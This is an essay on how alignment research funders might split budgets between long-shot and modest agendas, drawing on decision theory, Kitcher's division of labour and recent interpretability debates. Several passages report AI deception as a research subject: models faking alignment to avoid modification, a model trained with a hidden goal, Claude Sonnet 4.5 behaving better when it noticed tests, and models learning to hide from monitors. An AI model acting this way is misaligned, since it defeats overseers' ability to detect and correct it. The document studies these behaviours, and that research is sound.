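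For each of the 13 cases, Gan calculates the lowest probability of catastrophe that a fully informed regulator could achieve with fixed shares. A rule's regret is how far its own probability of catastrophe exceeds that minimum. Gan then tests all combinations of shares in steps of half a percentage point, keeps those that stay within both limits in every case, and picks the one whose largest regret is smallest. If customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end, the best rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers.

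| How safety research works | Risk with the starting shares | Risk with the fixed rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 points |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 points |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 points |
| Protects less well against stronger models | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0 points |
| Also advances capabilities | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 points |
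| Also advances capabilities, and depends on the amount of computing power | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 points |

In the ten cases where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the regulator loses nothing by committing early. Productivity affects how much risk remains but not what a rule costs, and it hardly changes which rule within the budget is best. With other budgets, or if customers can't use the freed computing power, regret in these cases is still at most 0.28 points.

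The exception arises because safety work that also speeds up capability research causes less delay, and customers lose less. An informed regulator could then choose more safety research and stay within the limits, but the fixed rule can't, because it must stay within them in the other cases too. Learning whether safety work has this side effect would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

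The regulator is choosing how much to spend on safety research as a whole, so most of the uncertainty affects every rule in the same direction. The funder's uncertainty about p is more troublesome because p determines which agenda is better. Even the best division between the two agendas leaves a possible regret of 0.36 points, nearly as much as the modest agenda removes.

The low regrets that Gan reports also don't mean that the regulator is safe. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, catastrophe is almost certain under any affordable rule, so the outcomes barely differ and the regrets are small. These pessimistic cases therefore have little influence on the regulator's choice, just as the lowest estimates of p have little influence on the funder's. Gan acknowledges that the rules could rank differently if regret were measured by the accumulated hazard, which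 can keep rising when the probability of catastrophe is already close to 100%.

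## Arguments for reserving part of the budget for long shots

A reserve is a share of the budget that a funder sets aside for long shots. In the worked example, returns are proportional to funding, so a funder who maximizes expected risk reduction does best by putting all or none of the budget into long shots, and has no use for a reserve. Minimax regret divides the budget, but only because it ignores how likely each value of p is. A funder who wants to average over p and still divide the budget has to show that one of the example's other assumptions is wrong.

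### Diminishing returns

Proportional returns are the easiest assumption to doubt. The first people to join an agenda can take its most promising problems, and those who come later have to work on the rest. Suppose that value grows with the square root of funding, so that half the budget buys 71% of an agenda's expected risk reduction. If the long shot gets a share s, the total is 40p√s + 0.4√(1 − s) points. This is largest when the last dollar achieves equally much in both agendas, which happens at

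s = (40p)² / ((40p)² + 0.4²).

At the mean p of 1.45%, the long shot gets 68% of the budget and the total is 0.70 points, compared with 0.58 if the long shot gets the whole budget. At the median p of 0.32%, the long shot's share is 9% and the total is 0.42 points, barely more than the modest agenda's 0.4.

For any given split, the total rises linearly with p, so a funder who maximizes expected value should use the mean and give the long shot 68%. The 9% share suits a funder who has settled on 0.32% as a single estimate, for example by taking the geometric mean of the advisers' odds. Diminishing returns don't settle which estimate to use, but they reduce the loss from using the wrong one. If p is really 0.32%, a funder who gave the long shot 68% would get 0.33 points instead of the 0.42 available. With proportional returns, a funder who gave it everything would get 0.13 instead of 0.4.

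Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in alignment research. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the computing power it uses, but that is a different kind of research and a different resource. Karnofsky, who used to run the large funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), expected returns to diminish faster. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he guessed that once a cause such as AI risk was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year from his organization, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

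| How value grows with funding | Long shot's share at the mean p | Long shot's share at the median p |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100% | 0% |
| With the power 0.9 | 98% | less than 0.01% |
| With the square root | 68% | 9% |
| Doubles when funding rises tenfold | 63% | 16% |

The split depends less on p when returns diminish faster. But Karnofsky warned that diminishing returns probably don't justify diversifying when one option is better by orders of magnitude. With square-root returns and a p of 10%, the modest agenda would get only 1% of the budget.

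All the curves in the table except the proportional one have an infinite slope at zero, which favours reserving money for long shots. The first dollar given to any agenda is worth more than the last dollar given to another, so even a nearly hopeless agenda gets something. If the slope at zero is finite, a weak agenda may get nothing.

### Kitcher's division of labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked how scientists should divide themselves between two methods when everybody agrees which is better. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. Each is more likely to find it by X-ray crystallography than by guessing and building toy models, so they all choose crystallography, and they still haven't found the structure.

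In his model, each method has an intrinsic chance of success, p₁ or p₂, which it approaches as more people work on it. With n workers, the first method's chance is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly it responds to effort, and the second has the same form. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. If there are N scientists, the best number to assign to the first method is

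n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

The community should divide its scientists between the two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This is more likely when there are many scientists, the methods respond quickly to effort, or their chances are similar. Suppose the intrinsic chances, p₁ and p₂, are 60% and 20%, and kN is 3, so the whole community could achieve 95% of either method's potential. The best division puts 68% of the scientists on the better method and gives a 65% chance of success, compared with 57% if they all work on it.

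A funder can use the same formula with expected risk reduction in place of the chances. With kN at 3, the long shot gets 56% of the budget at the mean p and 31% at the median, 0.32%. With kN at 1, spending the whole budget on either agenda would achieve only 63% of its potential. The long shot then gets 68% at the mean and nothing at the median, where returns diminish too slowly to justify a reserve.

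Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people. Their returns are small at first, rise quickly, and then level off. If it takes the whole community to reach a method's full potential, everybody should work on the better method. In that case, a tenth of the community would achieve less than 3% of a method's potential. A reserve can therefore be too small to do much good, and a funder should find out how large a team a long shot needs before deciding what share of the budget to give it.

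Some of Kitcher's historical cases are closer to a long shot than the molecule example is. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology. He also thinks it was good for chemistry that Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of combustion long after most chemists had abandoned it, even though the theory was wrong.

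Scientists might divide themselves well between methods without a funder's help. If they all want a prize for finding the structure, a crowded method becomes less attractive because more people share the chance of winning. Kitcher shows that this competition can produce a stable split, roughly in proportion to the two methods' chances of success. But when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, nobody gains by being the first to switch to it. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once, and a funder could do the same by paying for a complete team.

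Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that scientists don't know enough to divide themselves this way. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. The split was close to ideal when each scientist could see what all the others were doing. When scientists could see only those within 12 units of them on a map 35 units across, most chose the easier project, and when they could see less than 7 units, nobody chose the harder one. They overestimated how much one more person would add to the easier project because they could see only a few of the people already on it. This strengthens the case for a reserve if a funder can see more of the field than researchers can. But the direction of the error may depend on the size of the field. In simulations where scientists disagreed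 about how hard the projects were, groups of 500 put too many people on the easier project, while a group of 50 put too many on the harder one.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a method has an intrinsic chance of success between zero and one. Phlogiston chemistry, for example, could never have explained combustion, however many people worked on it. On this view, p₁ and p₂ are the bets scientists would make, and scientists with different beliefs will calculate different ideal divisions. Kitcher's formula therefore can't settle the disagreement between Christiano and Matolcsi about p.

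The value of dividing labour does not mean that researchers should look for unusual ideas for their own sake. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best way to make discoveries. They also argue that an earlier model by Weisberg and Muldoon, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches, fails to establish that dividing the labour leads to more knowledge.

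### Many attempts

Each long shot will probably fail, but a funder could back many to raise the chance that at least one succeeds. AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved into alignment from brain-computer interfaces, makes this case for neglected approaches. It thinks alignment researchers have explored only a small part of the plausible ideas and may have settled on approaches that are better than similar ones but far from the best. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 63%, compared with 9.6% for ten approaches.

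These figures assume that every approach is fully funded, so ten cost ten times as much as one. If a funder instead splits the budget for one approach equally among ten, and the chance of success is proportional to funding, each has a 0.1% chance and the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 1%. If the chance of success grows with the square root of funding, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 3.1%. With a fixed budget, the argument for funding many approaches therefore depends on diminishing returns, unless the approaches are cheap.

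Successes may also overlap. Once one long shot has removed 40 of the 50 points of risk, a second can remove at most 10 more. If only the first success counts, ten independent long shots, each with the break-even 1% chance of success, would remove 3.8 points in expectation, while ten modest agendas would remove 4 points for the same money if their benefits added up.

AE Studio treats the agendas' chances of success as independent for simplicity, but alignment agendas share several possible causes of failure, such as running out of time. In every row of the table, each agenda has a 1% chance of success.

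| What the agendas have in common | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% | 63% |
| A 50% chance that there is too little time for any of them | 9.1% | 43% |
| A 90% chance that an assumption they all need is false | 6.5% | 10% |
| They all succeed or all fail | 1% | 1% |

Shared causes of failure matter most when a funder backs many agendas. In the third row, the second ten agendas add much less than the first ten, and after about 40, another agenda that relies on the same assumption adds almost nothing.

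Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out which alignment techniques would fail together. They started from the idea of protecting a system with several safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together. Dung and Mai then judged how well seven alignment techniques would work under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, or models that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.

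Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Two expensive techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoid most of these weaknesses. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do and then trains a stronger AI on the results. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of the others, even if it is more likely to fail.

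The expensive techniques share a different weakness, since competing companies may refuse to pay for them. A funder who backed both would be protected against several technical surprises but not against that refusal. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgements of 49 combinations. Still, advisers can probably identify what would make two agendas fail together more easily than they can estimate each agenda's chance of success, and a funder needs to know the shared causes of failure to judge how much a second agenda adds.

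Attempts can also become dependent on each other because researchers talk. Weisberg's *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which ten scientists test two rival hypotheses and share their data. Scientists who each heard from only two neighbours settled on the correct hypothesis more often than those who heard from everybody, but took about five times as long. Keeping research teams apart may therefore stop them from all giving up on a good idea after a few bad results. But advanced AI may be only years away, so the delay could do more harm than the mistakes avoided.

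### Pilots and staged funding

A funder who doesn't know p can spend a little money to learn more about it. Suppose a pilot that costs 5% of the budget would reveal whether p is above 1%. There is a one in three chance that it is, in which case the funder backs the long shot and gets 1.56 points on average. Otherwise, the funder backs the modest agenda and gets 0.4 points. The overall average is 0.79 points, or 0.75 after paying for the pilot, compared with 0.58 for the best choice without one. A pilot like this would be worth up to about 27% of the budget.

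But no real pilot is always right. If this one were right 80% of the time, the plan would be worth 0.63 points. At 70%, it would be worth 0.58, no better than backing the long shot immediately.

Pilots are best at exposing early mistakes. They can show that a method fails on small networks, that a key conjecture has a counterexample, or that the researchers can't agree on what counts as success. Passing a pilot is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose that agendas that will eventually succeed pass their pilots 90% of the time, and the rest pass 50% of the time. If an agenda has a 1% chance of success, failing the pilot lowers that chance to 0.2%, but passing raises it only to 1.8%.

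A pilot also can't test a method on systems that don't exist yet. Dung and Mai give several reasons why success with today's models may not last. People can judge the answers of current models, but may be unable to tell whether a far more capable system is telling the truth. A model may also behave well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere, or behave well only to avoid being changed. A pilot could succeed in all these cases.

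An agenda that needs a critical mass of people has the opposite problem, because a small experiment will probably fail even if the agenda is sound. In Kitcher's second model, a team with 5% of the necessary people achieves only 0.7% of a method's potential, so its failure is almost no evidence against the method. A pilot for such an agenda needs to test one of its assumptions instead of attempting a small version of the whole project.

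Making grants can also help a funder discover projects. Open Philanthropy found that its willingness to fund a cause strongly influenced which opportunities it came across, and it called making grants for this purpose "giving to learn". A funder may see no good proposals for long shots because researchers don't expect anyone to pay for them.

A funder could support an agenda in stages, adding money after each good result, but stages take time. If waiting for the pilot's result lowered the long shot's chance of finishing before the deadline by more than about a third, the funder would do better to skip the pilot. Short grants also make it hard to hire. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes increasing support for housing reform after early activists proved unexpectedly effective, but it recommends grants of several years so that organizations can plan and recruit. A funder could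 combine staged funding with long grants by promising several years' salary in advance and making only expansion depend on results.

This argument supports only a temporary reserve. Once the pilot has shown whether p is above or below 1%, a funder whose returns are proportional to spending should again give the whole budget to one agenda.

### If alignment is hard

A funder who backs only modest agendas may have no protection against the worlds with the most risk, because those agendas might work only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* sets out an extreme version of this argument, in which nothing that researchers can finish soon would reduce the risk. They should then work on larger projects, even if a catastrophe will probably come first, because the shorter projects would be worthless. The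 writer doesn't hold this view and favours funding a variety of projects. A commenter objected that nobody could be confident that all near-term approaches will fail, since researchers have hardly tried any.

The argument doesn't require such confidence. Christiano put a 20–30% chance on existing methods breaking down before superhuman AI. If the estimate of 0.4 points for the modest agenda didn't include this possibility, a 25% chance of breakdown would reduce it to 0.3 points and lower the long shot's break-even probability from 1% to 0.75%. With square-root returns, the long shot's share of the budget would rise from 68% to 79% at the mean p, and from 9% to 15% at the median. If the estimate already included the chance of breakdown, these figures would stay the same.

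A long shot may also be less likely to work when alignment is hard. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 90% risk. The average risk is 50%, as in the example. If the long shot works, it lowers the risk to 10%, which is a reduction of 80 percentage points if alignment is hard and none if it is easy. The average reduction is therefore 40 points, also as in the example. Now suppose the long shot's chance of success is 2.6% if alignment is easy and 0.3% if it is hard. Its average chance of success is still 1.45%, but its expected risk reduction is only 0.5 × 80 × 0.003, or 0.12 points, well below the modest agenda's 0.4.

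So a funder who uses this argument should ask advisers for the long shot's chance of success if alignment is hard, not only its overall chance. ARC's supporters might say that the chance for ARC's research doesn't fall much in that case, since its explanations are supposed to work however a network behaves. That would be harder to argue for a long shot backed because it extends today's training methods.

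### Worldview diversification and hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy became known for dividing its money among causes it couldn't easily compare. Karnofsky called this worldview diversification, where a worldview is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. He estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens' suffering doesn't matter. The two are unlikely to do about the same amount of good per dollar.

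One of his arguments is about expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews and one is five times as good as each of the others. Dividing the money equally gives 5 units of good from the best one and 1 from each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Giving all the money to the best one multiplies its funding by ten, but by his rough rule this only doubles the good it does, to 10 units.

Another argument is based on an agreement that people with different values might make before they know which of them will be rich. Under this agreement, whoever ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on what the others care about. With returns that diminish this fast, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while the others would gain a great deal.

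Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the funder's current account of the policy, mainly argues that some values have no common scale. The funder divides money according to how credible each worldview seems and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard. That reason hardly applies to alignment agendas. The advisers in the worked example all want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and they can measure the benefit of both agendas in points. They disagree about a fact, so they have less need to bargain and more reason to look for evidence about p. The argument from diminishing returns still applies, and so does Karnofsky's point that a funder who keeps staff and contacts in several areas can expand quickly in one of them after changing its mind.

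Karnofsky is also known for hits-based giving. In 2016, Open Philanthropy announced that it would fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, as they do in venture capital. Its examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy argued that philanthropists are well placed to take such risks because they don't need to make a profit or justify their choices to voters.

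Examples chosen because they succeeded are weak evidence of how often such bets succeed. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the possibility of survivorship bias but replied that there have been few philanthropists on that scale to choose from. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it. Coefficient Giving now reports failures too, including gene-drive research that has not yet saved anyone from malaria. It has also become a little more cautious. Because it suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, it regards uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer safer projects, even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value.

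A funder who follows hits-based giving ignores the chance of failure and compares expected values. In the worked example, this again means giving long shots either the whole budget or none of it, so hits-based giving is also not an argument for a reserve.

### Small funders, quotas and harmful projects

These calculations all assume that nobody else funds alignment research. But when returns diminish, the value of the next dollar depends on how the whole field divides its money, so a small funder should give to whatever the field has underfunded. Suppose the field's ideal share for long shots is 68%, as it is with square-root returns and the mean p. If the field gives them 10%, the next dollar does more than four times as much good there as in modest work, and a small funder should give them its whole budget, not 68% of it. If the field gives them 80%, the next dollar does about 1.4 times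 as much good in modest work, and the small funder should give long shots nothing.

Coefficient Giving thinks that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Coefficient Giving can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of its largest partner, Good Ventures, partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some organizations. These opportunities needn't be long shots. Small donors also have to know what others are funding, because if they all notice the same gap, they may fill it several times over.

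A large funder that must spend a fixed share of its budget on long shots every year will have to accept weak ones when good ones are scarce, and applicants will learn to describe ordinary projects as bold. Suppose a funder reserves 20% of its budget and finds good proposals for only half of that. If it spends the other half on agendas with a p of 0.1%, it loses 0.036 points compared with spending that money on modest work. That loss is nearly a tenth of what the modest agenda would achieve with the whole budget.

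Coefficient Giving uses a minimum expected return for every grant instead of a quota. In the worked example, a minimum of 0.4 points for the whole budget would allow any long shot with p above 1%. But the funder needs an estimate of p for each proposal, and the people making the estimates may be biased against unusual ideas. Coefficient Giving says that consensus tends to filter out such ideas. A quota makes the most sense as a correction for this bias. The funder can limit the harm from a quota by letting unspent money carry over to the next year or go to modest agendas.

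A funder who can't estimate anything might divide the money equally. The forum post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes an investment theorem by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal. As an investor becomes less sure of the probabilities, the split that best limits the worst case approaches an equal one. The theorem assumes that all the options are similarly uncertain, which isn't true of the long shot and the modest agenda in the worked example. The share reserved for long shots also depends on how the funder counts the options. With one long shot and one modest agenda, it is 50%, but if the funder lists the modest agenda as three projects, it falls to 25%.

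Finally, some long shots could do harm. In a discussion of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, one writer points out that, unlike in venture capital, where shareholders can lose only what they invested, a failed research project can make a catastrophe more likely. For example, one of AE Studio's ten proposals is to train AI systems on signals from people's brains. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio, says this invites wireheading, in which a system learns to produce the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. AE Studio had itself warned that devices that make people more capable could also help bad actors or teach AI systems how to manipulate us.

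Backing many long shots makes this worse, because the harms from failures can add up while later successes may repeat what the first achieved. Suppose each agenda has an independent 1% chance of removing 40 points of risk, only the first success counts, and every failure adds 0.2 points. Ten agendas would remove 3.8 points in expectation and add 2. A hundred would remove about 25 and add about 20, so the last ninety would cost nine times as much as the first ten and bring a net gain of less than 4 points. AE Studio itself says that an agenda needs a convincing plan for avoiding such risks and isn't viable if nobody can avoid them. A funder who applied that test first would have fewer agendas to back than the 63% calculation assumes.

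## How alignment researchers and funders have divided their effort

Researchers pick their own projects, AI companies decide which teams to pay for, and a few funders respond to the proposals they receive, so no one centrally sets the share of alignment research that goes to long shots. In 2025 and 2026, several people in these groups argued publicly about how to make these choices, first over interpretability and then over funding.

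### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it. The field's most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network almost completely, so that people could tell whether it had a hidden goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up that aim over the previous year. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and tests its work on proxy tasks, objective tests on today's models that stand in for problems with future ones.

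Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance that it will be "a medium big deal". He still thinks it was right to find out how far the ambitious version could go.

Much of the evidence that changed the team's mind came from sparse autoencoders. These approximate a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will match a concept people recognize. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder of a given sparsity could reproduce the original activations. It found designs that reduced the error, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error showed about how well anyone understood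 the network.

The team learned more from proxy tasks. Its prediction that a classifier built from the autoencoder's concepts would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget selected knowledge, but they were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. Most succeeded. The winning team had autoencoders, and its New York member finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. Google DeepMind cautions that some solutions amounted to a clever search through suspicious training documents, which might not be available in a real case.

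The team's main example of the new approach is also from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become good at noticing tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better despite years of work. The team acknowledges that such a direction might carry some misalignment, which would inflate the 8%, but doubts that this happened here.

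These results are stronger evidence against one method than against the goal. If an agenda depends on autoencoders, their failure to beat simple tools should lower its p considerably. It should lower p less for other routes to full understanding, though in Wu's model a failed approach is also some evidence that the whole problem is hard. The team also gives broader reasons for pessimism. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment misleading. Modern models also use tools and reason at length, so their behaviour depends on much more than a single pass through the network.

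The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities in two to five. Exploratory projects usually get about two weeks before someone has to look for a proxy task. Such a short pilot may be enough to show that a technique is no better than a simple alternative, but most sound ten-year projects would also have little to show after two weeks.

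The team concedes that basic science may produce the most important breakthroughs, and it wants some of the field to continue with it. But it thinks the next researcher should do pragmatic work, because most interpretability researchers prefer to follow their curiosity. It also says it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. If few people are doing it, diminishing returns would favour sending the next researcher there instead.

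### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao first argues that a model's behaviour often fits two different explanations, for example that it is cooperating or that it is scheming. Software developers have a similar problem when they debug by printing one value at a time. A debugger shows them the program's whole state, and they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong.

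The second argument is that future systems may be very different from present ones, and people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their supporters are hoping they will last long enough.

Gao also argues that ambitious work provides feedback. Researchers can replace part of a network with their explanation of it and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers use looser tests and try to move on to stricter ones. They have made progress on the looser tests. In 2022, the best explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar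 complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

That comparison makes the newer work look better than it is, because the team trained its models from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this but thinks it should be possible to extend the technique to existing models. The next milestone would be a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers could learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Gao grants that complete understanding may be impossible, but argues that "the point of doing research is to make big bets with big payoffs".

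One critic replied that the payoff was unclear. Full understanding is unattainable if it means holding the whole explanation in one's head, because a model contains far too much detail. If it means being able to answer any particular question given enough time, a person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires all the detail. The critic thought a weaker standard, requiring only that answers be more reliable than those from other methods, might be attainable, but saw little difference between that and pragmatic interpretability. This objection applies to the 40 points as well as to p. Nanda similarly told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't expect anything else to either.

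The same critic liked most of the ambitious agendas and wanted the field to keep pursuing them, partly because they were more likely to apply to future systems very different from today's. Another reader argued that pragmatic methods can achieve only limited results. If developers train a model to avoid whatever a monitor detects, they also reward it for hiding from the monitor, whereas a deeper explanation of the behavior might let them correct its cause. This reader thought that an agenda should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even though such an agenda could easily fail the two-week test.

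Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presents neural networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain uninterpreted, while even the smallest version of GPT-2 has over 100 million. Fully understanding a leading model therefore looks distant, although a method that worked on the tiny networks might scale. Pragmatic methods have a different problem. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, discusses activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about a network's activations. An oracle can be useful without explaining any mechanism, and it may make up the thoughts it reports. A high score on a proxy task may therefore be weak evidence of how the oracle would perform on a model that was trying to deceive it.

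*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing its practical successes, including a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time and improvements to newer network designs. These successes show that understanding how networks work can be useful in ways nobody planned. But a funder who wants to reduce risk can't simply count them as benefits, because they mostly made AI more capable.

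### The argument over "marginalist" research

Commenting on Google DeepMind's announcement, Richard Ngo objected to how the team chose its problems. He thought that asking how each project would have an impact within ten years would steer people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Ngo complained that a generation of safety researchers had a "marginalist mindset", and that whole areas of the field weren't even trying to solve alignment.

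Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who the team says held many of its views first, replied that some people simply believe small improvements can greatly reduce the risk. He thinks most progress in the world comes from such improvements. He listed several kinds of work that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring models' written reasoning and controlling models that may be misaligned.

Ngo then said that "marginalist" had been a poor word choice because it covered two different complaints. He thought some safety work was mainly useful for persuading politicians, while other work did try to align models but took an engineer's approach. He wanted more science, meaning research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognize in advance. He put pragmatic interpretability nominally in the engineering group but feared it would drift towards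 persuasion.

They disagreed partly about how small improvements affect the chance of catastrophe. Shah was surprised that Ngo put this chance below 50%. Shah argued that if the outcome is in doubt, many things should be able to shift it, so someone who thinks engineering is nearly useless should usually expect disaster. He allowed for exceptions, such as someone who sees a 70% chance that things will almost certainly go well and a 30% chance that they will almost certainly go badly.

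The modest agenda's payoff depends heavily on how likely each level of risk is, even when the average risk is the same. Suppose an improvement raises the odds of avoiding catastrophe by a tenth. If the risk is 30%, the improvement removes about 2 percentage points. If there is instead a 70% chance that the risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 99%, the average risk is still about 30%, but the improvement removes only 0.09 points, because the outcome is nearly settled in both cases. Two advisers who agree on the average risk and on what a technique does could therefore still give estimates of its payoff that differ twentyfold.

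They also disagreed about research that might backfire. Ngo considered only interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealized agents) robustly good, and was unsure whether most other safety work helped or harmed. Shah thought engineering work reduced risk substantially on average, even though he gave every part of the field at least a 10% chance of making things worse. If he is right about the 10%, a funder who rejected any agenda that might backfire would fund nothing. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had helped produce dangerous AI in the first place, so even the scientific work Ngo preferred might backfire.

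### Whether incentives work against ambition

Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, made a related complaint in May 2026. He wrote that the typical AI safety researcher should choose much more ambitious problems, but that jobs and funding rewarded the opposite. His main purpose was to thank people who had taken risks on such problems without much pay or recognition, including those whose work had led nowhere.

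Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, agreed about jobs but not about funding. AI companies pay well and tend to push people towards problems that matter now. But Shlegeris couldn't think of an ambitious direction the AI safety community should encourage more, and he thought readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, were too easily impressed by new ones. He was glad people had tried ARC's agenda, given what they knew beforehand. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably harmed the field by taking talented people away from better work. He also thought its ambitious atmosphere had made the research worse, and wished people had become pragmatic sooner or been more careful in claiming progress.

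Braun's list of worthwhile ambitious work included deep learning theory, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's research on AI that works like a brain. Shlegeris noted that Byrnes already had funding, and Braun answered that Byrnes could probably earn at least ten times as much at an AI company. A grant may be enough to keep a committed researcher working on a long shot but not to attract anyone else.

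Max Nadeau of Coefficient Giving then said he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants that his organization had made over the previous year for more ambitious work. He counted only grants for technical research by people who were trying to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, knew the literature on LessWrong very well, and used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. Many of the grants were only a few months old, so not all of the money had gone out. Nadeau thought he had probably forgotten some others.

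The figure was more than Coefficient Giving had spent on its two main calls for safety proposals in 2023 and 2024, and more than the spending of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder in the field. It shows that mathematical long shots can get substantial support. But it leaves out ambitious experiments and researchers from outside the community, and it may include mathematical projects with a good chance of modest success, so it isn't a total for long shots. Nadeau also didn't compare it with spending on everything else, so it can't show whether the share is too small. He presented it as a limit on how strong the bias could be, and said that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more.

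Other participants thought the hard part was judging the proposals. One estimated that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate a typical ambitious proposal, and that many of them strongly preferred other directions. Another reported that leading interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than funders sent them. If both are right, funders could better estimate a proposal's chance of success by sending these people more proposals, although reviewers' preferences for rival agendas would still affect their judgments. A third doubted that ambition itself was the right thing to encourage, since people who insist on it may ignore interesting findings they don't yet know how to scale up.

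### Resolution's bet on theory and automation

Soon afterwards, Coefficient Giving made a much larger bet on theory by funding Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Resolution describes its plan as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and says that if any one succeeded, it would give people more confidence in a superintelligent system before they built it.

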